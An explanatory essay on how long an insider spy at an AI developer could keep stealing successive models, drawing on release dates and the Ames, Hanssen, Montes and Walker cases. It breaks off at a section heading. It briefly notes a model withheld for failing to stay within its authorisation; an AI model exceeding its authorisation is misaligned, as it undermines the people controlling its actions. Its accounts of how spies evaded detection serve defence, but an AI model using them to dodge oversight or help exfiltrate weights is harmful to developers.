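# How long a spy on the staff of an AI developer could keep passing on each new model

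## Insiders, AI secrets and why length of service matters

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses the access an organisation has given them, and insider espionage is the theft of the organisation's secrets by such a person. Governments have long worried about insiders, and AI developers now have reason to worry too, because rival firms and foreign states want their secrets.

An AI company's secrets go out of date faster than most because the company keeps replacing its models. A spy who keeps the job, though, can steal each new model. How much harm one person could do this way depends on the duration of espionage, meaning the time from the first secret passed to the end of the spying.

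### How people become sources, and how the spying ends

A recruited source is an insider whom a foreign intelligence service persuades to spy when already in the job. The person may have been honest when hired, and a background check would then have found nothing, because the debt, grievance, pressure on relatives abroad or change of political conviction came later. A volunteer is an insider who offers secrets to a foreign service or firm unasked. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both volunteered, then sold secrets to Moscow for years. A placed source is already working for a foreign service when hired, as Kim Philby was when he joined British intelligence years after Soviet intelligence had recruited him. A background check has something to find in a placed source, but the foreign service may have to wait a long time before the new employee gets a post near anything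 worth taking.

An engineer who copies files in the last weeks of a job and takes them to a competitor is also a volunteer, even though no government is involved. This kind of spying may be over in a month. It can do great damage, but it supplies only one round of secrets.

Spying that goes on for longer usually involves a handler, the intelligence officer who directs a source and receives the material. The handler tells the source what the service wants, arranges payment, passes the material to specialists who can judge it, and tries to keep a nervous source calm. Where the secrets keep changing, the handler also asks for new material as it appears. This arrangement creates a risk for the foreign service, because people on its side now know that the source exists, and any of them may defect or talk.

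Spying ends when the source is caught, leaves the organisation, loses access or stops. Being caught gets most of the attention, but the other endings matter too. People change employers, managers reorganise teams, and a project lead may cut the list of people who can open a folder without suspecting anyone on it. A source may also lose heart or decide that the money is enough. Statisticians call the chance per unit of time that something ends its hazard rate, and a source faces all of these hazards at once. A small yearly chance of arrest therefore does not by itself imply a long spying career. The type of ending matters to the developer because it learns of a loss from an arrest but not from a quiet resignation.

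### What there is to steal

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, focused its study on protecting weights because they contain the results of everything expensive about a model, namely the computing, the data and the improvements in method. It cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure engineers fix before training starts, and the computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and thought a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. These prices are for models of 2023 and 2024, but the exact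 figures matter less than the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one.

Weights are also bulky. A model with one trillion parameters takes up a terabyte if each is stored in one byte, and two terabytes if each is stored in two. A terabyte of plain text would fill about 300 million pages. RAND cited an estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes, expected later models to be larger, and argued that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It also argued that many employees use the weights but few need to read out the whole file, so a company can give them an interface that lets them use the model and resists copying. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

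Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers these insights. Unlike weights, they are scattered across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and the memories of staff, rather than contained in a single file. Some would fit in a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and someone could pick one up by looking at a screen. RAND had noted the same difficulty with architecture in 2024, because it is a small piece of information, many more people need to know it, and an engineer can carry it out of the building in their head.

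Code falls somewhere between weights and insights. The programs that train, test and run models are text files, much smaller than the weights, and engineers read and change them every day. They also record many insights exactly, in a form that another company's engineers could use without understanding every choice. Some AI developers also design their own chips, and those designs are files too, but a thief needs a factory that can make the chip, and a chip takes years to get from design to data centre.

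Some of these secrets stay useful longer than others. Whoever holds stolen weights can run and adapt the model, but the developer's next model will overtake it. A good technique may keep working through several models. OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, nineteen days after its top model, GPT-6 Astra, and wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained them with methods similar to Astra's. This launch announcement gives little detail on how much the methods overlap, but if the description is right, a spy who had passed on Astra's methods would already have passed on much of what went into the other two. The recipient would still have to do the training with its own computers and data, which is a demanding requirement.

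The difference also matters when a source leaves. An engineer who resigns loses access to the weights that day but can still pass on whatever insights they remember. That knowledge becomes more dated every month, because the engineer no longer learns about new work at the company.

### How fast one developer replaces its models

A model generation is a new model that makes the one before it out of date, but it is hard to decide when that has happened. Developers tend to give major releases a new whole number and smaller ones, known in the industry as point releases, a decimal. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each as the newest flagship "in the GPT-5 model family", but introduced GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence". A narrow count of generations therefore includes only changes of whole number, while a broad count also includes point releases.

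OpenAI publishes the dates of its releases, so its pace is easy to work out. Its *Changelog*, a running record of changes to the interface that programmers use, lists most of the GPT-5 series. Its *Model Release Notes* record the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that reached that interface almost three weeks after its launch. OpenAI's research page lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date of GPT-6.2, the newest numbered version as of late November 2026.

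| Release | Date | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 49 |

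The narrow count has one interval, the 392 days (about 13 months) from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The broad count has nine intervals over 467 days, an average of 52 days. Two of its entries are debatable, because GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialist model and OpenAI itself described GPT-6.1 Sol as "near-Astra", a cheaper model rather than a better one. Without those two, the average rises to 67 days. At this pace, a source who lasted two years would see one or two new generations on the narrow count and about eleven to fourteen new versions on the broad one.

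Neither figure is a very reliable measure of how fast stolen weights lose their value. The narrow count rests on a single interval and on names that OpenAI chooses. It leaves out o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and credited with setting a new standard in mathematics, science and coding. The broad count includes smaller improvements. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's new frontier model, but Rojas, citing OpenAI, reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. That is a good reason for a customer to switch, but a foreign service that had GPT-6 Astra's weights on 16 November would not have found them worthless on the 18th.

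OpenAI's retirements suggest a figure in between. It withdrew GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after launch, and GPT-5.1 on 11 March, after less than four. But companies retire models to save computing power and keep their menus short, and GPT-5 stayed available to programmers after it left ChatGPT. Four to six months is therefore a measure of commercial life, and a thief might find a model useful for longer.

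Release dates are also a poor guide to what an insider could reach. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. The public went straight from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, but some OpenAI staff could presumably use the version in between. Even a model that does go on sale exists inside the company first. The pace of new models can also drop. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed it when GPT-6.2 came out.

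### The claim and the reply

Suppose a developer tightens its controls so that a source who could once copy a new model within days now needs three months. The claim is that this delay achieves little if the source stays to pass on the next model.

Let *d* be the delay in days before a source can pass on a new model, and *T* the number of days between new models. If the source succeeds every time, the foreign service always has what the developer had *d* days earlier, so the gap stays at *d* for as long as the source is in place. Once the source is removed, the gap grows by one model every *T* days. Suppose *d* is 90. On the narrow count, where *T* is 392, the service would be one generation behind for 90 days out of every 392, about 23% of the time, and level for the rest. On the broad count, where *T* is 52, it would always be one or two versions behind.

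Whether a fixed lead counts as "little" depends on what the lead is for, so people who agree on all the arithmetic could still disagree about it. If a new model can find flaws in software, a developer could use a 90-day head start to help others repair them, which makes the delay worth having with each new model. A constant 90 days seems much less valuable if what matters is which country is ahead after five years.

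A spy may not succeed every time. To supply model after model, the spy must stay undetected, keep access and carry out each theft, and the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of all three. If, purely for illustration, each has a 90% chance of holding for each new model, the chance of stealing one model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The chance of stealing three in a row is about 39%.

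This version of the reply requires slightly too much of the source, however. If each new model makes the last one out of date, the foreign service needs only a recent one, so a source who misses the second model but gets the third has done the job. With the same invented numbers, survival and access still have to hold for all three models, but only the third theft has to work, which raises the chance from 39% to about 48%. This assumes that a failed theft loses only that model, when it can also expose the source.

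RAND's work supports both sides. The reply is strongest for weights, because if their size makes copying easier to monitor, as RAND argued, then every new model forces the spy to make another large copy and gives the developer another chance to notice. The claim is stronger when the secrets are insights. If a useful secret can pass in a short conversation, there may be no copy to notice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that cyber controls alone are insufficient. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, which gives each person only the secret information their job needs. This limits a spy's access but does little to help detect them, so a spy in a well-compartmentalized company might go unnoticed for ten years and see only a small part of each model.

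The two sides also tend to assume different things about what puts a spy at risk. Some of the risk builds up with time in the job, as when a defector talks, a colleague gets curious, or a routine re-check turns up unexplained money. If most of the risk is of this kind, a faster release schedule helps the spy, who supplies more models in the same number of years. The rest of the risk comes from each theft. If that is the larger part, a faster schedule means more thefts per year and a shorter career, and the number of models supplied may hardly change.

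## Official inquiries into Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen

Aldrich Ames sold CIA secrets to Moscow for almost nine years, and Robert Hanssen sold FBI secrets on and off for more than twenty-one. Both men changed jobs several times while spying, so their cases show what happens to a spy's supply of secrets when the work around him changes. Both cases are unusually well documented because each arrest led to more than one official investigation.

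The fullest public account of Ames is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The Committee relied heavily on the CIA Inspector General, whose team had interviewed more than 300 people that year, including Ames. A commission led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, reported on Hanssen in 2002. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Performance* in 2003, after its investigators had questioned Hanssen at length.

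### Ames and his seven posts

In September 1983 Ames became chief of the branch that checked the security of the CIA's Soviet operations. His job was to judge whether Soviet sources were genuine and whether Moscow had discovered any of them, so he could see every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. He also had permission to meet Soviet embassy officials in Washington, in the hope of recruiting one of them for the CIA.

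On 16 April 1985, Ames used this arrangement to leave an envelope at the embassy for the senior officer of the KGB, the Soviet Union's main intelligence service. The note inside described two or three cases and asked for $50,000. Ames believed the KGB already controlled the people in those cases, and he later described the plan as a one-time swindle to clear his debts. The KGB paid on 17 May. On 13 June, without being asked, he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources.

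Ames gave away CIA sources inside the KGB partly to protect himself, because they were the people best placed to learn about him and report him. This removed much of the danger of exposure from the Soviet side within two months of his first approach. But the KGB arrested the sources so quickly that the CIA could see something was badly wrong, which created a new danger for him. His handlers told him they regretted the quick arrests and blamed their political leaders. The Soviet Union executed ten of the sources he had named.

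Ames went on spying through six changes of post.

| Period | Post | What it let him see | Known contact with the KGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1983 – Oct 1985 | Chief of Soviet counterintelligence branch, headquarters | All CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers | First approach 16 April 1985, then regular meetings in Washington |
| Oct 1985 – July 1986 | Full-time Italian course | No operational post | Washington meetings continued; Bogotá, December 1985 |
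| July 1986 – July 1989 | Branch chief, Rome | Agents' true names, planned meetings, intelligence reports | Regular meetings in Rome |
| Sept – Dec 1989 | Chief of Western Europe branch, Soviet division | Nearly all the division's operations in the region | No meeting listed |
| Dec 1989 – 1990 | Chief of Czechoslovakia branch | Czechoslovak operations; personnel records of all operations officers at one grade | Vienna, June 1990 |
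| Oct 1990 – Aug 1991 | Analyst, Counterintelligence Center | Data on US double-agent operations | Bogotá, December 1990 |
| Sept – Nov 1991 | Head of a working group on the KGB | The Soviet division's staff and records, but not its current operations | No meeting listed |
| Dec 1991 – Feb 1994 | Counternarcotics Center | Cables on Russian and European affairs; wider computer access from 1993 | Bogotá, December 1991 and November 1993; Caracas, October 1992 |

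Ames's moves to new posts reduced the supply of documents but did not stop it. In Rome he carried bags of documents out of the office and handed over thick bundles at each meeting. Back in Washington, he and the KGB used hidden drop sites instead of meeting in person, and the sites held much less. He missed two meetings abroad because he confused the location. In August or September 1992, when he was working on the drug trade, he wrote to the KGB, "My lack of access frustrates me."

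Ames's access improved again in the autumn of 1993, when a change in the CIA's computer system opened new material to him, and he copied cables onto disks. According to the CIA Inspector General, wider computer access of this kind let him compromise a significant amount of sensitive data. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that he never passed on what he copied that autumn, because he did not meet his handlers again after early November.

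The KGB also gave Ames a financial reason to keep spying. In late 1985 it told him it was holding $2 million for him on top of his regular payments. By mid-1989 it had paid him about $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 in Moscow. CIA officials later guessed that the large payments at the end of his time in Rome were meant to keep him spying after he went home.

### Why the search for Ames took so long

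By the end of 1985 the CIA knew that the Soviet authorities had arrested several of its best sources. Edward Lee Howard, a former officer whom the agency had dismissed in 1983, was part of the explanation. He had fled abroad in September 1985. A review in mid-1988 counted 16 lost sources. Howard had certainly known about three and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six.

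The CIA's first real countermeasure came in January 1986, when its Soviet division limited knowledge of new cases to the few people working on them. The new cases seemed to survive, but Ames had left for his language course three months earlier, and his departure may have helped as much as the new rules did. The improvement weakened the search for the cause of the losses, because some officers later concluded that whatever had caused them was no longer a problem. An AI developer that cut access after a suspected leak could make the same mistake if the leaking then seemed to stop.

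In October 1986 the CIA assigned four people to search for a spy, two of them brought back from retirement. They compared the lost cases but drew up no formal list of suspects. They then spent months on the possibility that a Marine guard had let the KGB into the Moscow embassy, which most of them had ruled out by the end of August 1987. The KGB also spread false explanations for the losses, some through sources whom Ames had already exposed. The search was least active between 1988 and 1990, as the people on it moved to other work that their managers considered more important.

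Ames's misconduct was visible to his colleagues. One supervisor in Rome recalled that he was drunk about three times a week. He also failed to report many of his meetings with Soviet officials. One of his subordinates in Rome searched the office database and concluded that he was leaving meetings out, but told no senior manager. The FBI asked the CIA two or three times for the missing reports on his Washington meetings, but neither agency followed up. In 31 years at the CIA he never received an official reprimand.

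Some managers told the CIA Inspector General that heavy drinking was common among the CIA's clandestine officers and that others had worse problems than Ames. Managers also tended to deal with Ames by transferring him. One senior officer thought a posting to Rome was a good way to get a weak performer out of headquarters. In 1990 the head of the Soviet division wanted him out because of his poor work and security concerns, and Ames found a place in the Counterintelligence Center, whose chiefs knew about the concerns and thought they could manage them. His new job gave him access to data on nearly every double agent the United States was running.

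The best early lead on Ames came in November 1989, when a CIA employee who knew him and his wife well reported that he had come back from Rome with far more money than he had when he left. Ames was telling people that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, but the colleague knew that it was not. An investigator found that Ames, who earned less than $70,000 a year, had bought a house for $540,000 with no sign of a mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury reported three large cash transactions.

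The inquiry then stalled. The investigator left for a two-month training course and nobody covered for him. When he returned, his superiors sent him after leads they considered more pressing. He had also recently spent a year investigating another officer in the Soviet division who was spending far more than the job paid, and that officer's money had come from a spouse's inheritance. Ames's false story resembled the one the investigator had just found to be true. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Ames's wife's family was prominent and financially stable. The investigators put the inquiry on hold that autumn.

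Routine checks could wrongly clear a spy. Ames took a polygraph (lie detector) test on 2 May 1986, his first in ten years, and reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. The examiner accepted his explanation and passed him. Seven years later, FBI specialists reviewed the same charts and thought nobody had resolved that reaction. They also saw signs of deception in his answers about passing on secrets.

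Ames was due for another polygraph test in April 1991. This time he reacted to a question about hidden contacts with foreigners, so the examiner stopped, and four days later a different examiner passed him. Neither examiner had seen the background investigation that the CIA completed on the day of the first session, in which one colleague said that Ames's salary did not explain his spending and another said he would not be surprised if Ames was a spy. Polygraph tests can miss liars, but the larger failure here was that the examiners did not know what to ask about. Passing the test then made the search team less suspicious of Ames.

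### How the CIA and the FBI identified Ames

In April 1991 the CIA and the FBI agreed to search together. Their team listed 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and chose 29 for closer attention, a choice the members admitted was partly instinct. Every member listed Ames, although some thought other people more suspicious.

In the spring of 1992 the team reexamined Ames's finances, this time with records from banks and credit card companies. He and his wife had charged as much as $20,000 to $30,000 a month to their cards. In August the team found that many of his deposits matched the dates of his meetings with the Soviet embassy official in the mid-1980s. Until then, a rich family or even smuggling in Colombia could have explained the money.

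The team's final report, in March 1993, concluded that there had almost certainly been a KGB source in the CIA, but it mentioned Ames only as one of about 40 people with access. The FBI then opened a full investigation, tapped his telephone and searched his office, where it found 144 classified documents, most unrelated to his job. On 15 September 1993 a search of his household rubbish turned up a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá, and officials became certain that he was a spy. The FBI wanted to catch him passing documents, but he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business in late February 1994. It could not postpone the trip again without alerting him, so it arrested him on 21 February.

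An informant may also have helped identify Ames. The Los Angeles Times, in *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy*, reported that a former Communist intelligence officer gave the FBI information that let it focus on Ames in May 1993. The newspaper cited unnamed sources and the classified version of the Inspector General's report. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, however, wrote that a long effort to recruit Soviet officers who might know about the losses had produced only marginal results. If the newspaper was right, the public accounts overstate the importance of the bank records, although the team had matched the deposits to the meetings nine months before May 1993.

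The background checks and polygraph tests that every employee faced did not catch Ames. The evidence that did was mostly ordinary paperwork, such as records of property, bank deposits and approved meetings. Much of it existed by 1990, but nobody had put it together. The CIA Inspector General judged that neglect of the inquiry into his finances had alone delayed his identification by at least two years.

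### Hanssen's three periods of spying

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and moved to Soviet counterintelligence in New York in early 1979. Before that move, he had spent hours in an unmonitored room of closed case files and identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources. In November 1979 he offered to spy for the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service.

| Period | Post | What it let him see | Spying |
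|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 – early 1980s | Soviet counterintelligence, New York | The office's counterintelligence database | For the GRU, November 1979 to spring 1981 |
| Early 1980s – 1985 | Budget Unit, then Soviet Analytical Unit, headquarters | The FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources and technical operations | None known |
| Sept 1985 – Aug 1987 | Supervisor of a surveillance squad, New York | He passed much that he had learned in his previous post | For the KGB, from October 1985 |
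| Aug 1987 – 1990 | Supervisor, Soviet Analytical Unit | Very broad access to sensitive information | Continued |
| 1990 – June 1991 | Inspector's aide | Reports and documents from FBI field offices | Continued |
| June 1991 – Jan 1992 | Programme manager, Soviet Section | Work against Soviet attempts to acquire technology | Stopped in December 1991 |
| Jan 1992 – April 1994 | Chief of a unit on economic espionage and similar threats | His unit's cases, and colleagues' files after he broke into their computers | Failed approach to the GRU, July 1993 |
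| April 1994 – Feb 1995 | Computer squad, Washington | Not recorded | None known |
| Feb 1995 – Jan 2001 | FBI liaison at the State Department | Thousands of FBI documents through the case computer system | For the KGB's successor, from July 1999 |
| Jan – Feb 2001 | Headquarters job in which the FBI could watch him | Not recorded | Arrest, 18 February 2001 |

Hanssen's three periods of spying add up to just over nine years, close to Ames's total, though they were spread over the twenty-two years that Webster (2002) cited in his Senate testimony, *Reforming the FBI in the 21st Century*. The GRU period lasted about a year and a half, the KGB period a little over six years and the last one about a year and seven months. A foreign service that depended on Hanssen would have received nothing for more than half of the time between his first delivery and his arrest, including seven and a half years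 in a row in the 1990s.

Hanssen took two long breaks from spying, neither because the FBI suspected him. In the spring of 1981 his wife found him with a letter from the GRU, and he says he confessed to a priest and broke off contact. He also gave guilt and confession as his reasons for stopping in December 1991, but the Justice Department's investigators doubted this. At the time, the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for spies. Both events made it more likely that he would be discovered.

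Hanssen started spying again because he still had access and nobody had caught him. In 1985 he had just left a unit full of secrets that would sell for a high price. In 1993 he approached a GRU officer in a garage and told him that he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The officer refused his package, the Russians protested to the US government, and the FBI investigated without identifying him. In 1999 he was short of money and had learned of the FBI's search for a major spy while browsing its computer system. A spy at an AI developer who has stopped passing on models may likewise start again while still employed there.

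### What Hanssen's colleagues and records showed

Unlike Ames, Hanssen looked respectable. He was a religious, anti-Communist father of six with no drinking problem and no conspicuous spending at the office. But in the late 1980s he told a Soviet defector things the defector should not have heard. Colleagues decided they could not trust him with highly sensitive information and tried informally to keep it from him. Someone reported the breach to a supervisor, but nobody wrote it down or took formal action.

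In August 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 of unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed them. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General believed that the supervisor had heard enough to justify some follow-up. No rule required the supervisor to pass the report on, and the FBI had no central office to collect such reports.

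In the early 1990s Hanssen broke into the computers of colleagues and superiors. When he grew nervous, he reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security, and nobody questioned him. Later, at the State Department, he tried to install password-breaking software on his FBI computer. Specialists noticed and reported it, but the security manager accepted his explanation that he had been trying to connect a printer. None of this went into his personnel or security file, so each person who dealt with him saw only one odd incident.

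Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) gives part of the reason Hanssen wasn't caught sooner. Webster's commission found that agents saw internal security measures as bureaucratic and thought that security investigations would harm their careers. The Los Angeles Times article *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* covers other findings, including that Hanssen had given inconsistent explanations of how he paid for an addition to his house and had opened about 500 case files that nobody had properly restricted.

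In 25 years at the FBI, Hanssen never took a polygraph test or filled in a financial disclosure form. The FBI re-examined his background only once, in 1996. The investigators did not interview him or see his personnel file, security file or credit reports, and they mostly spoke to people he had suggested. The FBI later conceded that the review had raised warning signs that nobody resolved.

The FBI's clearest missed chance to catch Hanssen was in its computer system. The system could record who had searched for what, but the FBI looked at those records only after an allegation. Hanssen made thousands of searches, including some for his own name and address that he could hardly have explained innocently. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have marked him as worth investigating. This finding carries over well to an AI company, because the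 evidence was already in the employer's own logs and only needed regular review.

A polygraph test is a less certain remedy. Ames passed two, and told investigators that passing the 1986 one had given him confidence. After his arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random tests, but the FBI's most senior managers refused, mainly because they feared false accusations. Hanssen later said that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and that financial disclosure would have deterred him most, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the FBI's security.

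### The search for the wrong man

In late 1986 the FBI learned that Soviet authorities had arrested its two most important KGB sources, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Ames had named both men in June 1985, and Hanssen had confirmed the information that October. A team of six could not establish who in the FBI had known about the two cases, because the FBI had controlled its documents poorly and let the information spread too widely. The team therefore investigated nobody and reported in September 1987 that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

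Compartmentalization helps catch spies as well as limit what they take. If only ten people know a secret and it leaks, investigators have ten people to look at. The FBI could not list the people who had known the leaked secrets.

After Ames's arrest the FBI searched for another spy, reportedly a more damaging one. It assumed early on that the spy worked for the CIA and settled on one CIA officer as its suspect. The choice was understandable at first, but an extensive investigation found no conclusive evidence against him, and the FBI squad took his sometimes odd behaviour as support for its theory. It sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that described him as a major KGB spy and asked whether the government could prosecute him. Several senior FBI managers had serious doubts and expected the prosecutors to decline, but the report did not mention these doubts.

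Because of the mistake, the FBI went years without opening even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. The mistake also helped bring Hanssen back to spying. In the spring of 1999 he found the investigation on the FBI's computer system, where staff had mistakenly uploaded many such documents. He learned the suspect's name within a day and decided to warn the Russians and "save" the man. The officer, Brian Kelley, spent more than a year away from his job under suspicion of a crime that could have carried the death penalty, before the FBI cleared him.

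The search ended in late 2000, when the FBI received information that identified Hanssen. The FBI's history of the case attributes the identification to original Russian documents that the FBI and CIA had obtained. The FBI then offered him a senior job at headquarters, where it could watch him, and he started on 13 January 2001. On 12 February it found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a drop site. It arrested him six days later, after he left a package at another drop site.

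Routine security contributed almost nothing to exposing Hanssen. He had tried to protect himself from betrayal by not telling the Russians his name, but material they held still pointed to him, so he could be exposed from their side even though his handlers did not know who he was.

### How both men kept up the supply from job to job

Ames and Hanssen could keep passing secrets partly because both had built up a large stock of knowledge before they offered any of it. Ames made his most damaging delivery eight weeks after his first approach, and Hanssen passed some of his most damaging secrets to the KGB within two months of volunteering in 1985. An experienced AI researcher who turned spy could likewise hand over years of accumulated methods at once, and continued spying would then add only what was new.

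Second, their access did not closely match their jobs. Hanssen's liaison post took a few hours a day and had little to do with catching spies, yet his computer account gave him access to some of the FBI's most sensitive cases. When Ames moved to counternarcotics, he had less access and delivered less, until a change in the computer system widened his access again. A developer that ties access to a person's current project would therefore limit a spy who changes jobs. Moving a spy will achieve little if every employee's account opens most internal documents.

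Third, investigators did not tell Ames's managers at the Counternarcotics Center that he was under suspicion until shortly before the FBI opened its full inquiry. They feared that any restriction would alert him, and even after they had firm evidence, nobody deliberately tried to limit what he could see. Keeping a suspect in place helps investigators build a criminal case, but it also lets him go on taking secrets.

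Ana Montes, whose case the Defense Department's Inspector General also reviewed, was a placed source. Cuban intelligence recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she worked there until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. She did not depend on changes of job, and as she rose to become one of the agency's leading analysts on Cuba, she gained access to more of the information her handlers wanted. She relied largely on her memory, so there were few missing or copied documents to find. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but the agency interviewed her and took it no further. Several years passed before the FBI connected her to its search for an unidentified Cuban agent.

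None of the three cases exactly matches the theft of successive AI models. The name of a secret source does not go out of date every few months, but John Walker sold the US Navy's cipher keys, which changed regularly, so he had to keep delivering new ones for his secrets to stay useful.

### Spies the inquiries could not study

All these inquiries followed an arrest. The CIA Inspector General called Ames a careless spy, and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General wrote that Hanssen was no "master spy" and that much of his conduct was reckless. Security may have been so poor that even careless spies lasted for years. It may also be that careless spies are the ones who get caught, and that more careful ones have left no case to examine. Both could be true, and investigating a single arrest is not enough to distinguish them.

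The warning signs have a similar problem, because the investigators already knew who was guilty when they looked for those signs. In 1988, when the CIA reviewed 90 employees of an office that the KGB might have penetrated, the investigator found ten suspects but reported "so many problem personalities" that none stood out. The Inspector General also found that alcohol abuse does not predict espionage, because so many people drink too much and so few of them spy. Unexplained money is a better sign, but the officer with the inherited fortune showed that sign too.

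The inquiries also depended on what Ames and Hanssen chose to tell investigators. Both had agreed to cooperate as part of plea bargains. Investigators could check some of their statements against bank records and documents, but not their accounts of why they started, why they stopped or what would have deterred them. Webster had run the FBI from 1978 to 1987, so his commission was partly examining his own tenure.

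Hanssen was two months from mandatory retirement when the FBI arrested him. Without the information it received in late 2000, he would probably have retired with a mediocre record and one five-day suspension, for a physical altercation with a colleague.

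## John Walker and Klaus Fuchs: spies whose secrets kept changing

John Walker sold Moscow the settings of the US Navy's cipher machines, and Klaus Fuchs gave it the physics and then the design of the atomic bomb. Their information kept going out of date. The Navy changed its settings every day, and the bomb project went from theory to a working weapon in about four years. An insider who passed on successive AI models would fall between these cases, since a model stays useful for months longer than a cipher setting but loses its value much sooner than a weapon design.

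### How the Navy's key lists worked

A cipher machine scrambles a message so that only someone with a matching machine and the same settings can read it. *United States v. Whitworth* (1988), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling on Walker's main accomplice, distinguishes the "logic", which is the mathematical formula inside the machine, from the "keying material", which is the cards, tapes or printed lists that alter the settings. The Navy kept the same machines for years but changed the keying material every day. Crypto Museum explains that operators of the KW-7, widely used across the US forces, set it each morning from a daily key list. The receiver for the Navy's broadcasts to its ships took a new punched card before each day's transmission, according to jproc.ca's *KWR-37 (JASON)*.

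This arrangement took into account that a machine might be stolen. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, engineers designed the KL-7, an earlier model, to resist Soviet codebreakers even if its technical details leaked. A captured machine was little use without the day's key, which decrypted only that day's messages.

A foreign service could use next month's key list to read messages as the Navy sent them, and last month's list to read messages it had recorded off the air that month. Each list covered a fixed number of days, so to keep reading the Navy's messages, the service had to keep buying new lists.

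### Walker's supply, 1967 to 1976

In October 1967 Walker was a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk. He had twelve years of good performance reports, and his bar was failing. He walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with a handful of documents, including the next month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) describes how KGB officers compared the settings with papers from another spy and saw that they were genuine. *Decade of the Spy*, an official US account of the period's cases, dates the visit to late 1968, but Walker and the two KGB men who first ran him all gave October 1967.

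In early January 1968 Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, an American spy ship with a KW-7 and its manuals on board, and an aircraft soon took almost 800 pounds of cargo to Moscow, presumably from the ship. The Soviets now had both the machine and a key list for it. The American services knew they had lost the machine, but they assumed that nobody could read their messages without the key lists, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which designed the machines, issued a modified KW-7 instead of replacing it. Station HYPO, a naval history blog, reports that Walker promptly sold the manual for the new version too.

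How much Walker could supply depended on his posting. In Norfolk, hundreds of messages crossed his desk in one watch, far more than he could copy. A training job in San Diego gave him much less, and he had to rely on a classified library. On the supply ship Niagara Falls, he had access to cipher material again but was far from his drop sites. To make one delivery in 1972, he flew home from Vietnam and then rejoined the ship in Hong Kong.

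Walker later claimed that he had mostly sold old key lists, which the Navy guarded less closely, and that the KGB had told him to avoid future ones. There were only two scheduled drops a year, so by his account the Soviets could have read current messages for a couple of months each year. USNI News doubts that many commentators believe him. His first delivery was a list for the coming month, and he had an obvious reason to play down the damage. But if he was even partly right, the KGB was content with a steady supply of old keys.

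Vitaliy Yurchenko, a senior KGB officer who defected in 1985, said that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages and that it considered the operation the most important in its history. Boris Solomatin, the station chief who met Walker at the embassy, later said that the names Aldrich Ames sold were "a one-time event", whereas Walker provided continuing intelligence and over time taught the Soviets how the American military thought.

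### Jerry Whitworth as successor

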